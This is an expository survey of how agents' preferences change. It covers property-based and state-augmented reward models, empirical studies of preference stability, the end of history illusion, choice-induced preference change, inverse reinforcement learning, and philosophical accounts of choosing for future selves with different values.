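In Dietrich and List's (2011) account, an agent's preferences may change without new information or a new ranking of everything that could matter. Every option has various properties, but only some of them motivate the agent at any given time. The agent has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties and compares options by the motivating properties each one has. Preferences change when different properties start to motivate the agent.

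Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the account with a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. The student ranks bundles of these properties in this order: both, the professor alone, mathematics alone, neither. Her preferences among the degrees then depend on which of these properties motivate her.

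| What motivates her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| The professor and mathematics | Medicine ≻ physics ≻ biology |
| The professor only | Medicine ≻ physics ~ biology |
| Mathematics only | Physics ≻ medicine ~ biology |
| Neither | Medicine ~ physics ~ biology |

A student can switch from medicine to physics because she no longer cares who teaches her, even though she has always known who teaches what. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Dietrich and List think this is a more plausible picture of the mind than one that attributes every change in preference to information. If information explained every change, people would need beliefs and preferences about a far larger number of finely distinguished possibilities.

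The fixed ranking also rules out some changes in preference. The student can never come to prefer biology to medicine, because the two differ only in the professor, who either counts in favour of medicine or does not count at all. If she did come to prefer biology, either her ranking of bundles would have changed or the list of properties would be incomplete.

Strohmaier and Messerli think the account cannot cover every change of preference, because it rules out some that are possible. Suppose another student ranks mathematics below having neither property, and also ranks the two properties together below having neither. The account implies that he will never prefer physics to medicine, whatever motivates him. Yet people who dislike mathematics sometimes become enthusiastic about it, and no principle of rationality or known law of psychology forbids this. Strohmaier and Messerli also point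 out that a ranking of bundles is much like a preference. If it is one, the first student's preferences between degrees are derived from it, and her fundamental preference never changes.

### Adding the agent's condition to the state

In a Markov decision process, the equivalent method is state augmentation. The modeller replaces the state s with a pair (s, x), where x describes the agent's own condition. The reward r(s, x, a) for taking action a can then vary with x, while the function r stays fixed.

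An experiment that the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 shows how useful this can be. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, a sugar solution would flow into their mouths, and that when another appeared, they would get a solution far saltier than seawater. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and shrink away from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that made them severely salt-deficient, a state these rats had never experienced. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

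A learning algorithm that stores a single value for each lever would instead keep avoiding the salt lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it good. The rats' behavior makes sense if the value of salt is a fixed function of how much the body needs, and the rat combines that need with its memory of what the lever predicts. The experiment does not establish that a rat's brain contains such a function, and one can still say that the rats' preferences changed. But the augmented description also explains when they changed and in which direction.

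Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, gives a formula for such a function. The body has an ideal level of salt, water, warmth and so on. The agent's drive measures how far the body is from those levels, and its reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls. In a simple version, the drive is the square of the distance from an ideal salt level of 10, and a mouthful of salt raises the level by 2. At a level of 4, the mouthful reduces the drive from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20. At a level of 8, the drive falls from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. At a level of 10, the drive rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. The same function makes salt very attractive, mildly attractive or unpleasant, depending on how much salt the body already has.

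Economists treat habits in much the same way. As Jacobs explains, they summarise a person's past consumption in a "habit stock", in which older consumption usually counts for less. The larger the stock, the less utility she gets from a given amount today. Jacobs reports a result by the economist Frans Spinnewyn that someone who foresees the effect of her habits behaves exactly like someone whose enjoyment does not depend on the past, but who faces different prices and starts with different wealth. A modeller can therefore describe her past as affecting either what she enjoys or what things cost her, and predict the same behaviour.

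### When a fit proves nothing

Mathematically, x can be a label for whatever tastes the agent has at the time, even if no one could measure it. The woman in the café then has a single reward function, which makes the second café worth 2 in the state "likes the jazz" and 1 in the state "tired of the jazz". This method can turn any sequence of reward functions into one.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an even simpler construction. For any policy, they define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that function. A man who buys mustards in alphabetical order and throws away every third jar is therefore maximising a function that rewards exactly this behaviour. Everitt and colleagues state the point for agents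 that cannot rewrite their own utility functions.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. In those tasks, the reward function had to make several policies exactly tied for best and all others worse, whereas here it only has to make one policy best, and others may tie with it.

The mustard buyer's function doesn't explain his behaviour because the modeller copied it from that behaviour. Anyone using it to predict what he will do next must already know his policy. Jacobs makes a similar point about people's choices in general. Circumstances always change between choices, so a complicated enough set of stable preferences can fit any series of choices after the fact. But the economists Robert Michael and Gary Becker complained in 1973 that one could also explain any observation by saying that tastes had changed. Since both hypotheses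 can be made to fit, proponents of each have to say in advance what behaviour would count against it.

One way to do this is to measure the added variable independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Robinson and Berridge controlled the rats' need for salt, so they could have found that the rats went on avoiding the lever. A researcher could similarly count a music lover's hours of training. It is much harder to measure a heroin user's "euphoric capital" without inferring it from his heroin use. Stigler and Becker's prediction about taxes helps because it connects the growth of his use with his response to prices, which researchers can observe separately.

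Holding part of the model fixed across occasions also helps. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) does this with an account close to Dietrich and List's. Its example is an employer who compares job candidates by attributes such as education, experience and race. Once she becomes aware that race has been influencing her, she can decide to disregard it in future. Her ranking of bundles of attributes never changes, so if the same attributes matter to her in two periods, she must make the same choices in both. She can reverse a choice only after becoming aware of some attribute. Boissonnet and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions reduce what the model can explain. For example, the employer can start or stop taking experience into account, but she cannot change her attitude to it. Testing the model also takes a lot of data, because they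 assume that an observer knows what she would choose from every possible set of candidates in every period.

Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which a person with changing tastes makes the same consumption plan whether she is naive or sophisticated, and a fixed utility function would also produce that plan. The paper also derives tests of whether someone's consumption fits this pattern. If it does, even good data on her spending provides no evidence about whether her tastes changed.

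Another test of the redescription is whether the agent would restrict its own later options. An agent that maximises one fixed function with a constant discount factor gains nothing from doing so, because it will later choose what it now wants itself to choose. Hammond's potential addict would pay to put the drug out of her reach, whereas Stigler and Becker state that preventing their heroin user from using heroin would make him worse off if he correctly foresaw the consequences.

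According to Jacobs, critics such as the economist Thomas Schelling replied that some addicts willingly go into hospital to be cured, which suggests that they are unhappy with their addiction. Becker answered that an addict may have made a reasonable bet when he started, without knowing how strongly each dose would increase his addiction. This can explain his regret and why he would want treatment, since a cure would improve his condition. It does not explain why he would pay for a locked door that only keeps him from the drug. A modeller could explain that too by including a penalty for resisting temptation in the function, but would then need separate evidence for the penalty.

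### A pill that makes tap water delicious

A fixed function that fits someone's behaviour well may still be the wrong guide to what she should do. Suppose a woman drinks a glass of wine every evening. The wine is worth 3 to her, and a glass of tap water would be worth 1. Someone offers her a free, harmless pill that would permanently make her love tap water. A glass of it would then be worth 5 to her, and she would drink it instead of wine.

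| | By her tastes when she drinks | By her present tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill and drink wine | 3 | 3 |
| Take the pill and drink water | 5 | 1 |

State augmentation with her tastes as x gives the first column of numbers. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of evenings is then worth 50 with the pill and 30 without it, so she should take the pill. By her present tastes, the evenings with the pill are worth only 10, so she should refuse it. The woman in the café used this second calculation when her taste was about to flip.

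Her past choices cannot show which calculation is right for her, because her tastes have never changed before and the two calculations have always agreed. Whether she takes the pill would not settle it either. If she takes it, the augmented function fits her choice. If she refuses, a modeller can subtract 25 for the act of taking the pill, which reduces its value from 50 to 25, and a single fixed function again fits everything she does. Since some fixed function fits either decision, the existence of one gives her no reason to prefer either.

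What she should do depends on why she drinks wine. If she drinks it only for pleasure, the pill is a cheap source of pleasure, and Stigler and Becker could treat it as capital that makes water more productive of pleasure. This treatment is less convincing when someone cares about a thing for its own sake. A father might refuse a pill that would make him enjoy television more than he now enjoys his children's company, without being mistaken about how much he would enjoy it.

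Some economists have adopted the first kind of scoring. Jacobs describes a model by Ng and Wang (2001) in which people adjust their preferences to maximize their utility, as judged by the new preferences, minus the cost of adjusting. A poor person might therefore become less materialistic. In 1954, the economist John Harsanyi applied similar reasoning to whole communities. He thought they had to decide how much to spend on satisfying people's tastes and how much on changing them. Critics, many of them Marxists, objected that this would let interest groups manipulate what people want. AI systems that can alter their users' tastes raise the same worry.

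Anyone who constructs the augmented function also has to decide how the woman's utilities before and after the pill compare, and her preferences at either time do not determine this. Her preferences before the pill give one utility scale and her preferences after it give another, each with an arbitrary zero and unit. Halving every number on the second scale would describe her later preferences equally well, but water would then be worth 2.5 instead of 5, and refusing the pill would score higher on the augmented function.

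An augmented function does not always favour changing oneself to get more reward. Suppose a function gave an animal 20 for a mouthful of salt when it was badly deficient and 4 when it was nearly full, with no penalty for becoming deficient. The animal would gain by running down its salt before eating any. Keramati and Gutkin's formula removes this incentive by giving a negative reward for losing salt. In the simple version above, falling from 10 to 4 gives a reward of −36. Restoring the level one step later gives 36, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 32.4, so the animal ends up 3.6 worse off if it makes itself crave salt.

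## How well a fixed function fits human behaviour

Every record of behaviour fits some fixed function, so finding one after the fact reveals nothing about people. A better test is to estimate a simple function from someone's choices today and check whether it still describes her next year. Researchers have mostly done this for three features of a person's utility function: how willing she is to take risks, how much she discounts the future, and how much she cares about what other people get.

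### Measuring the same people twice

Researchers usually measure how stable preferences are by asking the same people the same questions on two occasions and correlating the answers. A correlation of 1 means the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means they do not help at all. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects the results of nearly thirty such studies. Among those with at least 100 people, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for time. The only study of social preferences that large followed 196 people in Vietnam for six years and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. These figures may be too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results, and journals are less likely to accept them.

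One of the more careful studies, Meier and Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, took place at a Boston centre that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 at a later date and a smaller sum sooner, and one visitor in ten received the money from a randomly drawn choice. The 203 people who gave usable answers in both years made the same choice 73 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. The discount factors calculated from those choices were less stable, with a correlation of 0.25.

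The Boston visitors as a group were almost exactly as patient in 2008 as in 2007. Such averages can hide a lot of individual change, because people who become more patient offset people who become less so. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, also found that preferences were stable for the group but not for individuals between 2013 and 2015.

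Social preferences look steadier in newer work. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, recruited 1,009 Americans online in 2015 and questioned them up to six times over four years. Each time, participants made six decisions about dividing money between themselves and a stranger, which together gave a score from competitive to altruistic. The correlation between scores was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. People were fairly consistent about whether to consider the stranger, but much less consistent about how, such as whether to be fair or self-sacrificing. The four-year correlations for these more specific preferences were about 0.24 to 0.31.

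Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes from several kinds of evidence that attitudes to risk are moderately stable, whereas standard economic theory assumes they are perfectly constant. She recommends judging their stability as psychologists judge that of personality, by whether people roughly keep their place relative to others. By this standard, someone who is bolder than most when young should still be bolder than most at 60, even if everyone has grown more cautious.

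This standard is much weaker than requiring a fixed utility function. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone's function had changed. Attitudes to risk, time and other people are also only general features of a function. The child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer tax accounting may have been equally patient and generous throughout.

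### Separating change from error

A low correlation does not show that preferences have changed either, because people misread questions, answer carelessly or choose at random between options they like equally. Suppose that 70 per cent of the variation in a questionnaire's scores reflects real differences between people, and the rest is random error. Suppose also that people's real attitudes correlate at 0.95 from one year to the next. The scores will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, after one year and 0.7 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.54, after five years.

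The example suggests how to tell random error from gradual change. Random error lowers the correlation by the same proportion however long the interval, while gradual change lowers it further as time passes. In the study by Frei and colleagues, a week is too short for much real change, so the one-week correlation of 0.79 is below 1 mostly because of error. Dividing the four-year correlation of 0.58 by 0.79 gives about 0.73 as a rough estimate of the correlation between people's underlying attitudes four years apart. This is still below 1, so by this estimate some of the instability is real change.

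Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, applies a more formal version of this idea to up to 15 years of data from a Dutch household survey. In the model, a person's answer is her true preference plus an error. Her true preference this year is α times last year's, plus a random shock and the effect of characteristics such as age. If α is 1 and the shocks are small, preferences are stable. Salamanca found that errors made up more than 30 per cent of the variation in answers and the shocks were tiny. A statistical test rejected an α of 1 for risk aversion but not for patience. Even risk aversion changed so slowly that one could treat it as constant over a few years.

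The amount of measurement error depends on how researchers measure preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on attitudes to risk from 579,114 people in 33 long-running surveys. They used a model that separates error from change to estimate each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Results from two rounds of a typical lottery task would therefore correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody's preferences had changed. The average correlation between different measures was only 0.17, so "risk preference" may not be one thing that could be stable or unstable.

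In Chuang and Schechter's own data, from villages in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010, the correlations for risk were close to zero. One question offered a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble cannot turn out worse, yet 19 per cent of people in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009 took the certain sum, even after a second explanation. If as many again misunderstood but happened to choose the gamble, then 38 per cent in 2007 and 54 per cent in 2009 did not understand the question. Leaving out those who took the certain sum did not raise the correlations, so this mistake does not fully explain why they were so low.

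The same villagers answered simple questions about trust much more consistently. Their answers about trusting people in their village were at least as closely related when given eight years apart as when given closer together, which suggests that the answers varied mainly because of error rather than changes in trust.

To estimate how much inconsistency error alone would produce, Meier and Sprenger simulated people who all had the same unchanging preferences but sometimes chose the less preferred option. With an error rate close to those in earlier experiments, two rounds of simulated choices had a correlation of 0.45, close to the 0.46 for real choices. But more than 99 per cent of the simulated people contradicted themselves within a single list of choices, compared with 14 per cent of the real people. Real mistakes evidently follow a different pattern, so the similar correlations are weak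 evidence that the Boston visitors' preferences were stable.

If life events changed people's preferences, those events should help predict whose preferences change. In Boston, changes in income, employment and family size predicted almost nothing. Preuss (2021) similarly found that a long list of life events did not explain changes in how forward-looking people were in Dutch and German surveys, and considers measurement error the most likely cause. The studies of earthquakes, floods and similar disasters that Chuang and Schechter reviewed conflict, with some finding that disasters made people more averse to risk, others that they made people less averse, and others no effect.

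There are exceptions. Castillo and Hernandez, in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, interviewed 1,262 farming households four times between 2019 and 2022 and found that their risk tolerance shifted for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic. A temporary change may reflect people's circumstances more than their fundamental preferences. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also reports systematic variation in how individuals discount the future, which random error would not produce. Any of these reasons could explain why Halevy's students often changed their minds within four weeks.

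### The end of history illusion

People's behaviour depends on their preferences and on how they expect those preferences to change. The woman in the café avoided a wasted walk only because she knew her taste would flip. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argue that people of all ages expect to change much less than they will.

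Their studies involved more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 18-year-olds with the reports of 28-year-olds, since both cover the years from 18 to 28. For personality, values and preferences such as favourite food, music and hobbies, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Older people reported less change than younger people, but they too predicted less change than those ten years older reported.

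In a smaller study, people said on average that they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier perform now.

The method's main weakness is that it compares different people and relies on their memories. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the 18-year-olds' predictions could be correct. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that measured several thousand Americans' personalities twice, about a decade apart. They concluded that the error was more in the predictions than in the memories. The check covered personality but not tastes in food or music.

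People can also expect to change without knowing how, and the method fails to record this. Suppose a woman scores 5 on a scale of sociability and thinks that in ten years she will score either 3 or 7, with equal probability. She is certain that she will change by two points, but her best single guess is still 5, which the method counts as a prediction of no change. The same problem affects questions about favourites. If each of her favourites has a 60 per cent chance of lasting the decade, her best guess about each one is that it will last, so she will predict no changes even though she should expect to lose 40 per cent of her favourites.

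The concert prices partly avoid this problem, since someone who thinks she may lose interest in a band should offer less for a ticket, whatever she expects to like instead. But the two tickets differ in other ways, because a band that was someone's favourite ten years ago may be past its best, and she may already have seen it several times. The studies make it plausible that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, but do not reliably show how large the underestimate is.

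### Whether choosing changes preferences

Psychologists have long suspected that people's choices change their preferences, whereas a fixed reward function determines choices and is not affected by them. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate a set of household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate all the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, and reduce the discomfort by thinking less of it. Many later experiments with this design, known as the free-choice paradigm, found the same result.

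In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a man's ratings are imprecise, and he rates two posters 5 out of 10 when he really values one at 6 and the other at 4. When he has to choose, he will probably take the one he values at 6. If his errors average out the next time he rates them, the chosen poster will score about 6 and the other about 4. The gap will have grown from 0 to about 2, though he likes each poster as much as before.

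Chen and Risen tested this by moving the choice to after both ratings. The choice could not have changed ratings that people had already given, yet the ratings moved apart in the same way, with the items people later chose rising between the first rating and the second. At least part of the effect found in half a century of experiments was therefore an artefact.

Later researchers used this reversed order as a control. They measured how far ratings moved apart in each order and treated the difference between the two as the effect of choosing. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, clearly above zero.

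Another solution is to use a choice that cannot reveal people's existing tastes. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would flash on a screen too briefly to see. But the screen showed only meaningless symbols, and the researchers assigned the "chosen" destination afterwards. People then rated it higher than before, but not when they believed that a computer had made the choice. The choice must have changed their tastes, because their earlier tastes could not have influenced it.

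The effect is real, but these experiments mostly concern options that people initially liked about equally. They show that choosing can create a preference between such options, but not that it can reverse a strong one. A modeller could also keep the reward function fixed by adding past choices to the state, as economists do with habits.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers who want a machine to help people often try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's recorded actions. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. Researchers usually assume that the reward function stays the same throughout the data and that the agent's choices are optimal or close to it.

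The Boltzmann model is a common way to express "nearly". It makes the probability of an action a proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best action. The formula can also be used to infer reward differences from choices. If β is 1, the difference in reward between two actions is the natural logarithm of how many times more often the agent chooses one than the other.

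Suppose a program watches a woman choose where to have coffee on 100 mornings. She can go to a café that plays jazz, a bakery or a quiet café. After 50 mornings she tires of jazz and starts to prefer quiet. The table shows her visits and, in brackets, the rewards the program would infer with β = 1 and the bakery's reward set to 0.

| Mornings | Jazz café | Bakery | Quiet café |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 25 (0.22) | 20 (0) | 5 (−1.39) |
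| Last 50 | 5 (−1.39) | 20 (0) | 25 (0.22) |
| All 100 | 30 (−0.29) | 40 (0) | 30 (−0.29) |

From all 100 mornings, the program infers that she likes the bakery best and the other two equally. But the bakery was always her second choice, and she was never indifferent between jazz and quiet. An assistant that relied on the inferred function would send her to the bakery every day. Watching more people like her, or recording each visit more accurately, would only make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

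### Preferences and planning errors

The program also had to assume something about how the woman makes decisions. She may still love jazz and have gone to the quiet café because she confused the two addresses. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can never rule out explanations of this kind.

One model describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns R into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. But any reward function can produce any observed policy under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

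One might hope to rule out such planners by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not work, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the woman's case, they include the following:

- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, always doing the worst thing by her own standards, and her only goal is to avoid doing what she does.
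- She has no preferences, and simply follows her policy.

A program that maximises R can be changed to minimise −R by adding only a couple of symbols, and both versions produce the same behaviour. The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complicated than such programs, because it has to describe the person's actual tastes as well as their forgetfulness, bias and haste. A search for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to reject it.

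Everitt and colleagues had shown that a suitable reward function can make any policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result goes further because the observer no longer knows whether the agent is trying to get more reward or less. It also makes a change of preference much harder to detect, because a changing reward function with a constant planner can produce the same visits as a constant reward function with a planner that starts making mistakes on the fifty-first morning.

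People nevertheless judge each other's wishes fairly well every day, because they assume a great deal about how other people think. They assume, for example, that someone who groans at a saxophone solo isn't enjoying it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers have to supply such assumptions, because no amount of behavioural data can provide them. If the woman says she is sick of jazz, her statement is useful evidence only if the program already includes the assumption that what people say is connected to what they want.

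### Letting the function vary

With an assumption about the planner in place, a program can allow the reward function to change. Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow developed a method for this in 2022, called dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. They represent the reward for being in a place s at time t as

rₜ(s) = w₁(t)u₁(s) + w₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a fixed map that assigns a value to every place, and each weight w(t) is how much that map matters at time t. The program estimates both the maps and the weights from behaviour. It assumes that the weights drift gradually, since otherwise it could explain every step as a change of taste.

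Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to recordings of mice exploring a branching maze. One group was thirsty and could get water at one point in the maze, while the other had plenty to drink at home. The method produced maps that a person can interpret as goals, such as getting water or returning home, with weights that rose and fell as the mice explored. As with the salt-deprived rats, one could attribute the variation to the animals' condition and keep a single function that takes thirst into account. With this method, though, researchers don't have to know in advance which conditions matter, or measure them.

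The drawback of assuming gradual drift is that the results depend on how fast the weights are allowed to change. If they can change quickly, the program has little data about each moment and may treat random choices as changes of taste. If they can change only slowly, it will miss a sudden change like the woman's, or spread it over many mornings. The data alone cannot show how fast preferences can change, for the same reason that they cannot separate preferences from errors.

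Behaviour can also change because the agent is still finding out what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers most. Her true reward function is fixed, but her early choices are a poor guide to it. The paper examines what a program can infer by watching such a learner.

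How well a program can infer a person's reward function from her choices depends on how she learns. If we assume only that her choices become, on average, almost as good as always taking the best option, a program can identify that option well enough by guessing that whatever she did last is best. Its total error is at most slightly more than the reward she loses while learning. But no program can be sure of recovering the rest of her reward function, because once she watches only thrillers, for example, it can learn little from her choices about whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

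The other assumption is that she always follows the Boltzmann model, using estimates of her own rewards that gradually become accurate. She then keeps watching some comedies and some westerns, in proportions that reflect how much she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program can recover her whole reward function, up to an arbitrary zero, by counting how often she has chosen each option. Her early mistakes matter less as the record grows.

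The same calculation put the bakery first. It works for the film viewer because her choices keep getting closer to one fixed set of preferences. After a real change of taste, the old choices accurately reflect preferences that no longer exist, and they also lose influence only as new choices accumulate. If the woman kept visiting the three places as she did in the last 50 mornings, the quiet café would catch up with the bakery only after 150 mornings with her new taste, three times as long as the program had observed her with the old one.

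## Choosing for a future self with different preferences

A person whose choice will change what she wants must decide which of her preferences to go by. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and conservation would suit her better because it leaves some room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. In the police she would probably come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her better than conservation suits her now.

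The fixed-reward-function model has no way to express Aneri's question. Under the model, she should maximise the expected value of her utility function, but she has one function now and may have another later. The woman in the café judged her walk by the tastes she had before setting out, but as the tap-water pill example showed, judging by later tastes can lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Present preferences only

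In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit set out the present-aim theory, according to which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves the aims she has when she acts. On this theory, Aneri should choose conservation. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs draws the same conclusion from decision theory, which he interprets as requiring people to use their current probabilities and utilities.

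Parfit's main argument is against a rival, the self-interest theory, on which a person should do what is best for herself over her whole life. A defender of that theory would tell Aneri that a stranger's aims give her no reason to act, because they are not hers. She can reply that the aims she would have as a police officer in ten years are not hers today. Parfit argued that if it can matter whose aims they are, it can also matter when she has them.

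The present-aim theory need not make people short-sighted, because many present preferences are about future satisfaction. Pettigrew imagines that he enjoys lemon sorbet most on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream most on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate, because he wants to enjoy what he eats. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a diner who wants a dessert but will be too full to want it after the meal. If he wants it only on the assumption that he will still want it later, his desire is conditional on its own persistence. His earlier and later selves then agree that he should not have the dessert once he no longer wants it.

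The theory is much less attractive for someone who lacks this concern for the future. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although on Tuesday he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. If only his present aims count, he is choosing correctly. Parfit also described a "critical" version of the theory, under which the man's indifference can count as irrational. That version no longer accepts every present preference, and it needs a separate account of which ones are defective.

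### Judging each life by the person who lives it

Aneri could instead use the preferences she will have when she lives with the outcome, but these depend on what she chooses. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. The table gives one set of numbers that fits the case. A positive number means she favours a life, and a negative number means she is against it.

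| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude if she marries | −2 | 0 |
| Her attitude if she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist lets each possible self judge only the life it leads. Marriage then scores −2 and single life scores 6, so single life is better for her. The 8 does not count because it is how she would feel about a marriage she never had.

This rule can overrule a preference she would have whatever she did. Suppose that if she married, she would give married life 0 and single life −2, while the other row stayed the same. Both possible selves would then prefer marriage. Bykvist still says single life is better for her, because she would be glad of it while she led it and would be indifferent to being married. He also shows that the obvious alternative, accepting any preference that both selves share, can produce a circular ranking of three possible lives, with the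 first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first.

Bricker reaches a similar view in the case of a would-be philosopher who can either take a post in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The man hates the idea of country life now, and would go on hating it as a taxi driver. But in Wyoming he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and he would be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker concludes that moving to Wyoming is the prudent choice. By prudence he means making the most of one's life by one's own standards, and he leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent. Bykvist's account is also about what is good for a person, so someone could accept both accounts and still agree with Parfit about what she has reason to do.

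Preferences also change within a single life, and Bricker deals with this by averaging the utilities a person gives that life at each moment she is alive. To explain why he does not add them up, he describes a man with incurable cancer who can die now, after 50 years, or live through a 51st year of mental and physical decline. At every moment of either life, the man gives the longer life a utility of 100 and the shorter one 101. With one utility for each year, the longer life totals 5,100 and the shorter one 5,050, although the man has always preferred the shorter. The averages are 100 and 101, which match his preference.

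Bricker's average includes past preferences. Bricker considers an author who has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece and finishes it just as a fatal disease strikes, then finds that he no longer cares about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. The author's earlier desire did not depend on his continuing to have it, since as a young man he would have refused to leave the decision to a self with different values. Bricker therefore thinks prudence has to take that desire into account. He acknowledges another conception of prudence, which ignores the past and implies that the author should leave the book unpublished.

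If each life is judged by the preferences of the person living it, it becomes too easy to improve a life by changing those preferences. Bricker considers a complacency pill that leaves people completely satisfied with whatever happens to them. By his measure, people seem to have reason to take it. He replies that such an abrupt change in someone's preferences is like death, so the satisfied person afterwards might not be the one who took the pill. But the move to Wyoming also transforms the philosopher, and Bricker's argument requires that the philosopher survive it. Bricker suspects that survival comes in degrees. If so, someone has to decide how much change is too much, and a measure of satisfaction does not settle that.

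Pettigrew's example of Deborah raises the same difficulty without a drug. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not have wanted any other. Her later gladness hardly seems a good reason to conceive now. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

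### A weighted average of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew thinks that Aneri wants to get what she values now but also wants to be free to outgrow those values. He therefore gives some weight to each of her selves. In a 2021 article, he describes treating himself as "a corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values, when he considers whether to adopt a child.

Let s be a complete course of events, including how a person's values develop. The value of an option a is

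V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + …]

P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a. Each U is the utility that one of her selves gives to s, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and may differ from one course of events to another.

Each self judges the whole course of events, not only the moments when it exists. Pettigrew shows why this matters with the example of a woman considering writing a novel. While she writes, she will care very much about having finished a novel, but once it is finished she will no longer care. If each moment counted only for how well it satisfied her desires at that moment, writing would seem pointless. Pettigrew thinks it could be quite rational, because on every day of writing she would be working towards something she valued.

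The formula combines utilities from different times but uses only present probabilities. Pettigrew reasons that a rational person's present beliefs already account for what she has learned and what she expects to learn. Beliefs at different times all aim at the truth about the same world, but he thinks values have no such common aim.

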